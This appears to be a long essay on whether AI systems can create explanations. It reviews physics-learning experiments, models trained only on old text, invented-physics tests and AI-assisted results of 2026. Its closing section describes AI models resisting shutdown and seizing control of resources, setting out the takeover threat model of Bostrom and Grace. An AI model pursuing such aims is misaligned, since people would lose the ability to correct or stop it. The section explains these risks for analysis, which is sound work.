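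The result applies less to a language model, because much of its training text comes from people who did intervene. Suppose a journal reports that doctors injected 100 volunteers and that 90 of them developed inflammation. The model is still only predicting text, but to predict this text well it needs the figure of 0.9, which the patient records could never supply. Textbooks also state directly what causes what. Thomas's argument is about passive observation, and he allows that training on deliberate interventions might lead to different results. The limit still applies to interventions that nobody has tried or written up.

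An agent can also run the experiment itself. Suppose mice follow the same pattern as the patients, and nine of the ten it injects develop inflammation. The probability of exactly nine is about 39 per cent if the protein is the cause and 1 per cent if it isn't, so ten mice provide strong evidence on a question that a million records left unanswered. GPT-6 Astra could likewise experiment in the ARC-AGI-3 games by pressing a key and seeing what changed.

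Agents can learn about causes, but they can know the result of an intervention without having an explanation for it. A system could memorise that injections cause inflammation without knowing how. Memorising becomes harder as the possible interventions multiply. With twenty proteins, each of which a doctor could add, remove or leave alone, there are about 3.5 billion (3^20) possible treatments. But if each protein depends directly on only two others, a model of the mechanism needs just 80 probabilities, four per protein, and a record of which proteins affect which. If a system kept giving the right answers for combinations that nobody had tried, it would most likely have something like this model.

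### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Training a network to predict doesn't necessarily give it such a model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* using the orbits of planets, which Kepler described by their shape and Newton explained by the force of gravity.

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and represented each system as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict what came next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position in systems it had not seen.

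If the network had learned Newton's law, it should have needed only a little more training to predict the force on a planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on the correct forces at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our solar system, but its answers for the other points were poor. They then repeated this with 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's answers. Five samples produced five different nonsensical formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When the program instead fitted the answers of a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

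One possible objection to this test is that the orbits don't fully determine the forces, since the force on a planet depends on its mass but its path hardly does. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two force readings from each system in the test. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it did no better.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Their networks nearly always chose legal moves, but when they trained one to draw the board, it often made mistakes. The incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had learned only as much about the board as it needed to choose a legal move.

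Predicting the planets' orbits may not have required an explanation either. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's geometry was enough to predict it. Knowing Newton's law would not have improved the network's score. The experiment therefore shows that a system can do one task very well without the explanation behind it, but not that it could do many different tasks that way.

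Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten force values, with nothing to indicate that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. They mostly did badly, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training data. This was a small test of models that are now well out of date, but it shows that a system can learn an explanation and still fail to recognize where it applies.

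### Networks that did better

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) had more success in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They trained a network on real observations of the sun, planets and moons, and obtained the correct law of gravitation from it. But they had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that physics works the same way in every place and direction. The network had to find only the masses and the formula for the force.

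In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued that Vafa's network had failed partly because of the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it couldn't accurately calculate distances or a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. They also added small random errors to the positions during training so that the network would learn to cope with its own mistakes.

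What it learned then depended on how much of the past it could see. With the last 100 positions, the network's internal activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only the last two, it encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because they show how far the planet has just moved, and the force determines how the next step will differ:

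next position ≈ current position + last step + (force ÷ mass) × (time between positions)²

The network that worked like Kepler, by fitting a curve through 100 points, made better long-range predictions than the one that worked like Newton, because small errors affect such a curve less. Anyone choosing between them by performance would therefore have chosen the network that represented the force less accurately.

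The researchers also supplied much of the insight. They limited the network to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and they found the force inside it because they knew to look for one. Their version of the problem was also easier, since every planet orbited a star of the same mass. Even so, the experiment shows that transformers can come to represent a force when they learn only to predict positions, so Vafa's result was not inevitable.

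Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, provide stronger evidence of this. They trained six video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. None could produce a normal swing beforehand, and the training rewarded them only for matching the videos, not for obeying any law. One test checked whether the models reproduced the fact that a pendulum takes longer over a wide swing than a narrow one, about 7 per cent longer at 60 degrees than at 10. This effect accounted for less than 1 per cent of the motion in the training videos, measured by squared displacement, but five of the six models reproduced it after seeing two seconds of a swing.

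Li and colleagues also changed the shaking halfway through a video by halving it, stopping it or switching to a different earthquake. The models had never seen such changes in training. Five of the six models responded accurately to at least 53 of the 63 changes, and the sixth to 27.

Low error was again a poor guide to what a model had learned. The generator Hunyuan had the second-lowest error of the six, but when it started from a single picture of the lamp raised to 60 degrees, the lamp stayed motionless in mid-air. Two networks that Li and colleagues trained from scratch were about twice as accurate as the best of the six on ordinary cases. But when three objects hung from the ceiling instead of one, these networks merged the objects into one, while all six generators kept them separate. Brief events were also difficult. In videos of a block rocking on the floor, the model that Li and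 colleagues tested reproduced only 31 per cent of the speed the block should lose at each impact.

Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in new cases, whatever goes on inside the model. Deutsch's side would call this too generous, because a real lamp also obeys the law but explains nothing. Vafa's test was harder in this respect, because the network had to produce a quantity it had never had to predict before. A similar test for the video models would measure how quickly they learn to report the tension in the lamp's rod.

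### From laws to predictions in physics

Scientists who mainly want accurate predictions may have little reason to insist on laws. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that the best-known uses of AI in physics have reversed the historical order of discovery. People first predicted from patterns, as Mayan astronomers did, then found formulas that fitted the data, such as Kepler's, and then found the principles from which such formulas follow, such as Newton's and Einstein's. AI's early successes in physics included BACON and Eureqa, which searched data for explicit formulas, but the celebrated recent systems make predictions without them. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins more accurately than decades of human effort had managed, and GraphCast forecasts the weather without the equations for how air moves.

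Shalyt and colleagues think something is lost when a system predicts well without explanations. When a theory makes a wrong prediction, physicists can ask which of its assumptions is at fault, and sometimes they replace the whole theory, but developers can only retrain a system that has no explicit assumptions. This is close to Popper's view that knowledge grows through criticism, because people need something definite to criticise.

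Shalyt and colleagues qualify the historical claim. They attribute the reversal to what researchers have chosen to build, not to a law of AI, and note that some still work on programs that find formulas. Their history is also approximate, since Ptolemy believed that his astronomy rested on principles and Kepler thought of his own laws as explanations. Some subjects may have no simple theory to discover, in which case accurate prediction may be the best anyone can hope for. They even consider that demanding theories people can understand might slow progress.

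These are substantial concessions, and the trend also depends on which systems count as prominent. The recent achievements they list include one that doesn't fit the trend, the formulas that language models derived for particle collisions. The famous predictors also owe much to explanations that people already had. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had determined in the lab, mostly by a method that relies on a theory of how crystals scatter X-rays. So even a machine that predicts without a theory of its own can depend on theories for its training data.

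### From performance to explanation

An examiner can't infer much from a single kind of prediction under familiar conditions, however accurate it is, as Vafa's network and AlphaFold both show. But an examiner can learn more from a well-chosen set of cases. In *Explanatory Learning*, Norelli, Mariani and colleagues (2022) built a game called Odeen, in which a secret rule labels rows of coloured shapes red or green. The player sees 32 labelled rows, tries to work out the rule, and then labels 1,176 new rows. One score counts correct labels, and another records whether the player found the rule. A player who follows a wrong rule that agrees with the right one on 99 per cent of the new rows gets 99 per cent on the first score and zero on the second.

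Yet both scores come from the same labels. Norelli and colleagues count the rule as found if the player's labels are closer to the true rule's labels than to those of any other possible rule, and they can check this because the game has only about 25,000 possible rules. Performance can therefore identify the rule when someone can list all the alternatives, which nobody can do for theories in immunology.

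Without such a list, an examiner can still choose tasks for which rival accounts of a system's success are likely to imply different results. New tasks make stored answers less plausible if the system has not trained on similar ones. If the tasks also vary widely, a system that relies on rules of thumb needs more and more rules, and it will probably fail where none applies. Interventions matter most, because a pattern that holds perfectly under observation may fail when someone intervenes. A system that did well on all these tasks, including combinations of interventions that nobody had tried, would almost certainly have something that functioned as an explanation. This would be a judgement of probability, since Block's table remains logically possible, but people make the same kind of judgement about one another.

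Correct predictions would still not show where the explanation behind them came from. A mechanic who learned about ignition leads at college can predict what a hosepipe will do to an engine just as well as the person who first worked it out. A system that performs well across many tasks could do the same with everything in the scientific literature and still fall short of Thomas's definition of AGI, which requires a system to create explanations without limit. This distinction is harder for Deutsch to make, because he thinks that anyone who learns a theory has to create it again. But if a system can take in a theory without doing that, the performance and explanation measures will give different results for as long as published theories cover the work. To find out whether the system can create explanations, an examiner would need to test it on problems that nobody had yet explained.

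## Whether AI systems have created explanations

By the end of 2026, AI systems had settled several questions that people had failed to answer for decades, including one from 1859. But a new answer isn't always a new explanation, and a system that helps to find an explanation may not have created it. In every case, it is useful to ask who chose the problem, whether the answer went beyond the data and methods people already had, who criticised it, and whether the result is hard to vary and has reach beyond the original problem.

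Noticing that something needs explaining is often a large part of a discovery, so a person who gives a system a well-chosen problem has already done some of the work. If the answer follows from known methods, finding it may take great skill but no new idea. A system that produces a thousand guesses for experts to sort through has left the criticism to them, which is half the job. Whether a result is hard to vary is the most difficult to judge, because nobody has a usable measure of it.

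### If GPT-8 solved quantum gravity

In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory, and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

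That looks like a concession, because Deutsch holds that an AGI has no fixed, testable criterion of success. He still maintained that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software. He said that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is mainly choosing what to aim for.

The two positions are compatible. Nobody could write down the correct answer beforehand, as with dark matter, so physicists would have to argue about GPT-8's theory and try to refute it, much as examiners do with a doctoral thesis. But Deutsch concedes that people could recognise a general intelligence from what it produces, without first understanding how it works.

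The model's story about why it chose the problem would be weaker evidence than the theory. A language model can write a plausible account of its choice whether or not the account is true, and people invent reasons for their choices too. A full record of the work would be better evidence than the story. It might show that the model abandoned two approaches and noticed a contradiction nobody had pointed out, or that OpenAI had told it to work on quantum gravity. Altman's case is informative only if the model succeeds. No human has solved quantum gravity, so failure would not be evidence against general intelligence.

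### A library that ends in 1911

Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI system given everything people knew before 1911 can rediscover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes this test.

Physicists might need decades to decide whether GPT-8's theory was right, but they have already spent a century trying to refute general relativity. General relativity is also a good example of an explanation with reach. Einstein developed it to reconcile gravity with his earlier theory of space and time, and it later accounted for black holes and the expansion of the universe.

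However, the library would already contain the problem. Physicists knew before 1911 that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, conflicted with special relativity. Einstein had also published the most important clue in 1907, that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. An examiner who asked the system to think about gravity would help it further. In a stricter test, the examiner would say nothing and see which problems the system identified on its own.

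Failing this test would prove little, because almost everyone in 1911 would have failed it. Thousands of physicists had access to the same library, but only one arrived at the theory, with help from mathematicians. Success would be impressive, provided the library contained nothing from after 1911.

### Models that have read only old text

Today's leading models can't take Hassabis's test because their training data contains many accounts of general relativity. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a model to pretend it is 1911 doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events. Researchers have therefore begun to train new models entirely on old text.

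Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was trained on text written before 1900. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1930, including newspapers, scientific journals and patents. TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text dated from 1700 to 1913.

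Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is difficult. Libraries add stamps and catalogue notes to old books, and modern software for reading scanned pages can insert present-day facts. Talkie's builders therefore used older software, but their model could still name the American president of 1936.

Modern knowledge can also leak in during the next stage of training, when a model learns to answer questions, because developers usually rely on people or modern models to write the examples and judge the answers. Modern models helped train GPT-1900, which would weaken any claim that it had rediscovered something. A modern model has been trained on text about relativity, so its choice of which answers to reward could steer the model being trained towards the theory without mentioning it.

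Luo and colleagues tried to limit this by building every practice answer from an old document, using only words from the source passage and a short list of common words such as "the". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues then measured how well TypewriterLM predicted the wording of descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Its predictions were worse for events after 1913, as they should be, while a modern model's predictions differed little between periods.

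These models are still weak at science. Luo and colleagues gave several of them two sets of multiple-choice school science questions, on which guessing would score about 25 per cent:

| Model | Parameters | Latest text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 56% | 36% |
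| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77% | 52% |

Some questions may involve facts or phrases that nobody used in 1900, so the scores probably understate what the older models learned. But a model that does little or no better than guessing on the harder school questions, as GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM do, is very unlikely to produce general relativity. Its failure would show that a small network trained on this collection of books is not enough, but not that a larger network would fail, just as GPT-2's blunders about bleach in a fuel tank did not show what GPT-3 would do.

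TypewriterLM's training data is also a poor match for what Einstein read. Most of it dates from the nineteenth century and all of it is in English, while Einstein published in German. A person reading eight hours a day would need about nine centuries to finish its 54 billion tokens. Einstein needed far less text, which is a striking difference in learning efficiency, whatever it implies about the ability to create explanations.

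### Physics in worlds that don't exist

An examiner can make up physics that a model has never seen, instead of removing what it knows about real physics. Zhang's July 2026 study did this with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one of the study's worlds, force determines an object's speed rather than its acceleration, so F = mv replaces Newton's F = ma. A block reaches full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops as soon as they let go.

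Each model received 12 everyday descriptions of this world without the rule behind them. It first had to propose a small set of rules that explained all 12, without using words such as "mass", "friction" or "Newton". Then it had to restate its rules precisely enough for someone else to apply, and after that use them to predict what would happen in new situations. Finally, it had to check its work for mistakes. Each step took place in a new session, where the model saw only its earlier written answers, not the reasoning behind them.

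Each model made five attempts. The table shows how many succeeded at each step, and how many produced a well-organised set of rules, without repetition or invented mechanisms:

| Model | Found the rules | Restated them | Predicted correctly | Organised them well | Passed everything |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

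Only six of the 15 attempts passed, but Claude and GPT-5.5 found the right rules every time. Claude sometimes distorted a rule when restating it, and GPT-5.5 often wrote down more rules than it needed. Redundant rules make an explanation easier to vary, because anyone can delete them without changing the predictions. Gemini usually fell back on Newton's law, but in three attempts it predicted correctly from rules that the judges had rejected, another case of good performance without the right explanation.

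The judges were versions of Claude and GPT, and people reviewed their disagreements. This may have favoured the Claude and GPT models being judged, and Gemini, which was not a judge, came last.

A second world followed Aristotle's physics, in which heavier objects fall faster and a cart stops because nobody is pushing it. This was difficult because models have read many times that Aristotle was wrong. They again passed six of 15 attempts. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity fell by 1 per cent a second, including temperatures, speeds and the motions of orbiting bodies, with no friction or other familiar cause. The models passed none of their attempts there. They almost always predicted correctly whether something would rise or fall, but they often used ordinary physics to work out the amount.

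The models were worst at criticising themselves. In the F = mv world, six attempts contained an error in the first three steps, and the model's review reported no error in five of them. In every world, the review reported no error in at least two thirds of the flawed attempts. A follower of Popper would consider this a more serious weakness than a failed prediction, because a system that can't find its own mistakes depends on someone else to improve its theories.

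The study is still a limited test of whether models can explain. F = mv is a regularity, like Kepler's laws, and the descriptions already contain most of what a solver needs to find it. The models also couldn't run experiments, whereas GPT-6 Astra learned the hidden rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by experimenting. Newer models might do much better, particularly if they could retain their reasoning between steps.

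### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Real discoveries avoid one problem with invented worlds, because no examiner knows the answer beforehand. The most famous discovery of 2026 is Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which thin out at a predictable average rate. A standard formula estimates that there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and it is wrong by only 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the actual distribution never strays far from the expected pattern (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The error grows roughly no faster than the square root of the number where the count stops.

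The problem came from Riemann, and Alpöge had planned since he was a student to work on it. The main idea of the proof is adapted from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a related problem, counting the solutions of certain equations. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most 100 solutions.

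Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and nobody knew how to do anything equivalent with whole numbers. Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simplified setting, then guided the work towards a more realistic case that resembled it. In that case, he and Claude looked at long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift imitating one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested using √X lifts when the sum over primes goes up to X, which means a million lifts when X is a trillion. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians, and he says Claude made dozens like it.

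The proof clearly went beyond what people already knew how to do, although it used much of what they knew. After a first look, Tao (2026) observed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it seemed to use the full power of modern work in several deep areas of number theory. The method also has reach within mathematics, since it proves a generalised version of the hypothesis that covers a family of related functions, and Alpöge expects it to extend further.

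It is harder to say how much of the idea was Claude's. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that an AGI would not have needed him. He is right about the guidance, which fits Thomas's warning about borrowed intelligence. His claim about AGI is weaker, because human mathematicians often need collaborators too.

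Alpöge also says that Claude was the expert in the later stages, and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics there. Claude can't have borrowed those steps from him, though it may have taken parts of them from published work. Other results needed much less guidance. Torres cites a report by Konstantin Kakaes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

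In an earlier episode, a model came closer to choosing its own problem. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't, but while trying it found a different result about the Riemann zeta function. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write a paper on the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. A person had set the direction, but recognising that an unexpected result is worth keeping is part of how scientists choose problems.

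### Proving that it's true and explaining why

Mathematicians had strong evidence that the Riemann proof was correct before any of them understood it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a computer checked all 175,187 files and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and statements the theorems depend on and found no errors.

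This was only one kind of criticism, because a checking program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones, not whether an idea is illuminating or a simpler argument would work. In *After Math* (2026), De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible one, which shows people what makes the theorem true. People used to produce both together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without grasping the ideas behind it. De Toffoli and Duede argue that AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, and that a mathematical problem isn't really solved until people have both. They were writing in September about OpenAI's answer to a question about fluid flow, but the distinction applies even better to the Riemann proof.

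In late November, people were still a long way from an intelligible proof. Rubinstein, working with three AI systems, wrote a 265-page guide for the classical case. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 further statements and proves none of them outright. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000.

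The proof could contain an explanation despite its length, since a theory in a language that nobody can read yet could still be a good theory. But its correctness doesn't show that it contains one, since a proof can work by checking a huge number of separate cases. The suggestion about chains of theta lifts is better evidence, because it gives a reason why the argument should work, and people can state it in a sentence. Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, soon shortened the proof, releasing a version on November 25 of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original 17 million. Most of the original text was therefore easy to vary, though this doesn't show whether the underlying ideas are.

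A written explanation can also fail to match the proof that a computer checked. Torres mentions a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean code for OpenAI's fluid-flow result did not correspond to the accompanying manuscript. A reader who trusted the manuscript because the code had passed would have been mistaken. For an examiner who wants to know whether a system can explain its results, a mismatch like this is a more serious problem than having no manuscript.

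Tao ranks the AI-assisted results that Alpöge and others announced on November 20 by how well people understand them. A proof about an idealised fluid without friction is readable. A proof about ordinary fluids is harder to read, but its strategy is clear and follows a route that experts had expected, which is to find an approximate solution by computer and then prove that an exact one lies close by. The Riemann proof ranks last, which suggests that people understand the most surprising result least, so they can't yet judge how good an explanation it contains.

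### Fourier transforms and fifty physics problems

Some of the year's other results are easier to classify. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a recorded sound, into its frequencies. The standard fast method takes about n log n steps for n measurements, and for decades nobody found a fundamentally faster one. In October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that improved on this very slightly, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In November OpenAI proved that the minimum number of steps, for methods that use only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, is about n√(log n). For a million measurements, log n is about 20 and √(log n) is about 4.5. Whether the new method would save time in practice depends on constant factors.

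The November proof, which Andreas Maier discusses in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026), also shows that no method of this kind can do better. A proof of a limit has to identify something that constrains every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so it comes much closer to explaining why than a faster algorithm, which only shows that something is possible. The related October result, on multiplying large numbers, contradicted most experts, who believed that n log n was the best possible there too. A model that merely repeated the prevailing opinion would have given the wrong answer.

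The physics results show great skill but perhaps little invention. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to a day. Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. It couldn't have memorised the answers, but physicists had chosen problems with definite answers that could be derived from known theories. In Thomas's terms, this is competence, the use of explanatory knowledge, rather than intelligence.

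Astra did contribute some criticism. Several of its answers that Chandra and colleagues first marked wrong were right, and the errors were in the human solutions. Torres reports that Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, and that readers using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours. AI models may be good at finding other people's mistakes even if they overlook their own.

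### Where the seeds came from

The clearest example of an explanation in the ordinary sense is a small one, and it concerns a cryptography standard that the United States adopted in 2000. The standard depended on several long numbers called seeds, which the National Security Agency had supplied without saying where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found ones that gave it a secret way in. An agency employee remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people spent years trying phrases.

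In less than half an hour, an internal Claude model worked out where the ECDSA curve seeds came from, as Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026). Someone had produced the seeds with an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

This explanation accounts for the seeds, which people could observe, by an event that nobody could observe any longer. It is extremely hard to vary. A seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong generator or starting time would have about one chance in 10^48 of producing it. Anyone can run the calculation and see whether the numbers match. The explanation has a little reach, since it makes a hidden weakness much less likely, but it explains little about the rest of cryptography.

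A search through possible generators and times finds nothing unless someone first has the right idea of what to search. A sceptic could object that Claude only searched, and some searching was surely necessary, but the human searchers had the same seeds and tried phrases instead. Programmers have long started random number generators from a clock, so Claude's contribution was to guess that this familiar method explained these particular numbers. A bookkeeper who guesses that a supplier has merged with another firm does the same kind of thing, and if the bookkeeper's guess counts as creating an explanation, Claude's should too.

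### Choosing what to test

A researcher with several possible explanations needs to decide which experiment will best distinguish them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same coding agent ran every experiment, so a model could not score well merely by writing better programs.

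Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing power for experiments. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Whether such a system could speed up the development of its successors is mainly a question about risk.

This is good evidence that models can direct criticism as well as receive it, at least in machine learning. It makes the poor self-reviews in Zhang's study look less like a permanent limit, although Zhang tested older models and asked them to judge a finished argument without running anything. But people chose the eight problems, so TasteVal did not measure whether a model can decide that a result is strange enough to deserve a new project, which a researcher also has to do.

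### Do models only recombine?

Critics often say that language models only rearrange what people have already written, and some call them "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021. Aaronson (2026) used the phrase ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and had to add a note about the irony because so many readers missed it.

The critics are right in one sense that AI systems recombine existing ideas, but so do people. Zhang describes how James Clerk Maxwell took four sets of existing laws about electricity and magnetism, noticed that they were inconsistent, and added a single term. The combined equations implied that light is an electromagnetic wave. Nearly everything in them came from other people, yet nobody thinks Maxwell merely recombined their work. His combination solved a problem that the separate parts did not.

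The cases from 2026 show that models can find combinations of this kind. The literature contained the material for the Riemann proof, but not the idea that a chain of theta lifts could imitate repeated zeros. The seeds had puzzled people for years. Experts who had the same information about multiplication as the model mostly expected the opposite result.

It is still defensible to make the narrower claim that AI systems have not created a new mathematical framework, such as calculus. Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They found AI examples of the first two but put only a question mark for the third, and none of the results above is clearly an example. That may change as mathematicians study the Riemann proof, because a trick that solves one problem sometimes develops into a general theory. Very few people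 have created such a framework either, so not having created one can't show that a system lacks general intelligence.

Many human discoveries would also fail if they had to satisfy all four questions. People usually make discoveries with help from others, so it would be unfair to require a machine to work without it. Anyone who proved the Riemann hypothesis would have got the problem from Riemann, and doctoral students often get theirs from a supervisor. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but a colleague's questions exposed a gap that took him and Richard Taylor more than a year to repair. Maxwell developed his ideas using an imaginary mechanism of whirling vortices that physicists later abandoned. William Thurston had deep insights into the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, but De Toffoli and Duede cite the view that his incomplete proofs held other mathematicians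 back.

In every AI case here, someone else supplied the problem, whereas some people have found the problem themselves and done everything else too. This may partly reflect how companies use their systems, since an agent that spends all its time on assigned work has no opportunity to choose its own problems. But until someone lets a system choose, there is little evidence that it would choose well. Deutsch regards this choice as central to human thought, so he can accept that Claude explained the seeds and still doubt that it is a general intelligence. The claim that AI systems create no explanations at all is much harder to defend.

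| Case | Who chose the problem? | Beyond known data and methods? | Who criticised it? | Hard to vary, with reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's general relativity, for comparison | Einstein | Yes | Einstein, then other physicists | Yes, with enormous reach |
| Altman's GPT-8, imagined | GPT-8 | Yes | Physicists | It would have to be |
| Hassabis's 1911 test, proposed | Largely the examiner | Yes, for the system | Physicists, over the past century | Yes, if the system succeeds |
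| F = mv world | Zhang | A new rule, but one the descriptions imply | AI judges and people; self-review was poor | Partly; some rule sets were redundant |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann and Alpöge | Yes, jointly with Alpöge | Alpöge and proof-checking programs | Reach within mathematics; too early to judge the rest |
| Fourier transform | People, as a long-standing problem | Yes | A proof-checking program | The limit covers every method of its kind |
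| 50 physics calculations | Physicists | New answers, known theories | Physicists, whose own errors Astra exposed | Mostly calculations, not explanations |
| Origin of the seeds | Valsorda and earlier searchers | A new guess from familiar parts | Anyone who reruns the generator | Very hard to vary, with little reach |
| TasteVal | Jaffe and Sherburn | New experiments on set problems | The model, by experiment | Not measured |

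## The risk that follows from task performance

A system doesn't have to be a general intelligence in Deutsch's sense to do serious harm. The usual argument that advanced AI could be dangerous is about what systems do, and it has four premises:

1. A system can carry out long plans in the world.
2. It may pursue aims that its makers did not intend.
3. Many aims are easier to achieve with more resources and less interference.
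4. People may fail to stop the system in time.

If all of these premises are true, a system could, without being asked, take control of things people depend on and prevent them from taking it back. None of the premises requires the system to create explanations, be a person or understand anything. They would apply even to Block's machine, if someone could build a version that looked up actions instead of remarks.

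They could also apply to the broad performer, which could break into computers using only known methods. A long plan will run into surprises, so a system carrying one out probably needs something that functions as an explanation of how the world works. But the harm to victims is the same whether the system created that explanation or learned it from people.

### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition measures intelligence by task performance and sets a very high threshold. The AI researcher Katja Grace sets a lower threshold in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where she outlines the case for existential risk (x-risk) by considering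 systems only somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Under that definition, the thesis is hard to deny. Programmers can make a strong chess program play to lose by changing how it scores positions, and it will search for moves as skilfully as before. The "almost" allows for a few exceptions, such as a system too simple to represent a complicated goal.

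The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that harmful goals are likely, and training could make them rare. Deutsch and those who agree with him object that a mind able to improve its ideas could also improve its moral ideas. That objection doesn't apply to the broad performer, because it has no new ideas.

Bostrom's other claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays in operation, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable and acquires resources. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could get what they want, since everything could be a red cube, but they would compete for energy if either project might fail for lack of it.

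### The attack on Hugging Face

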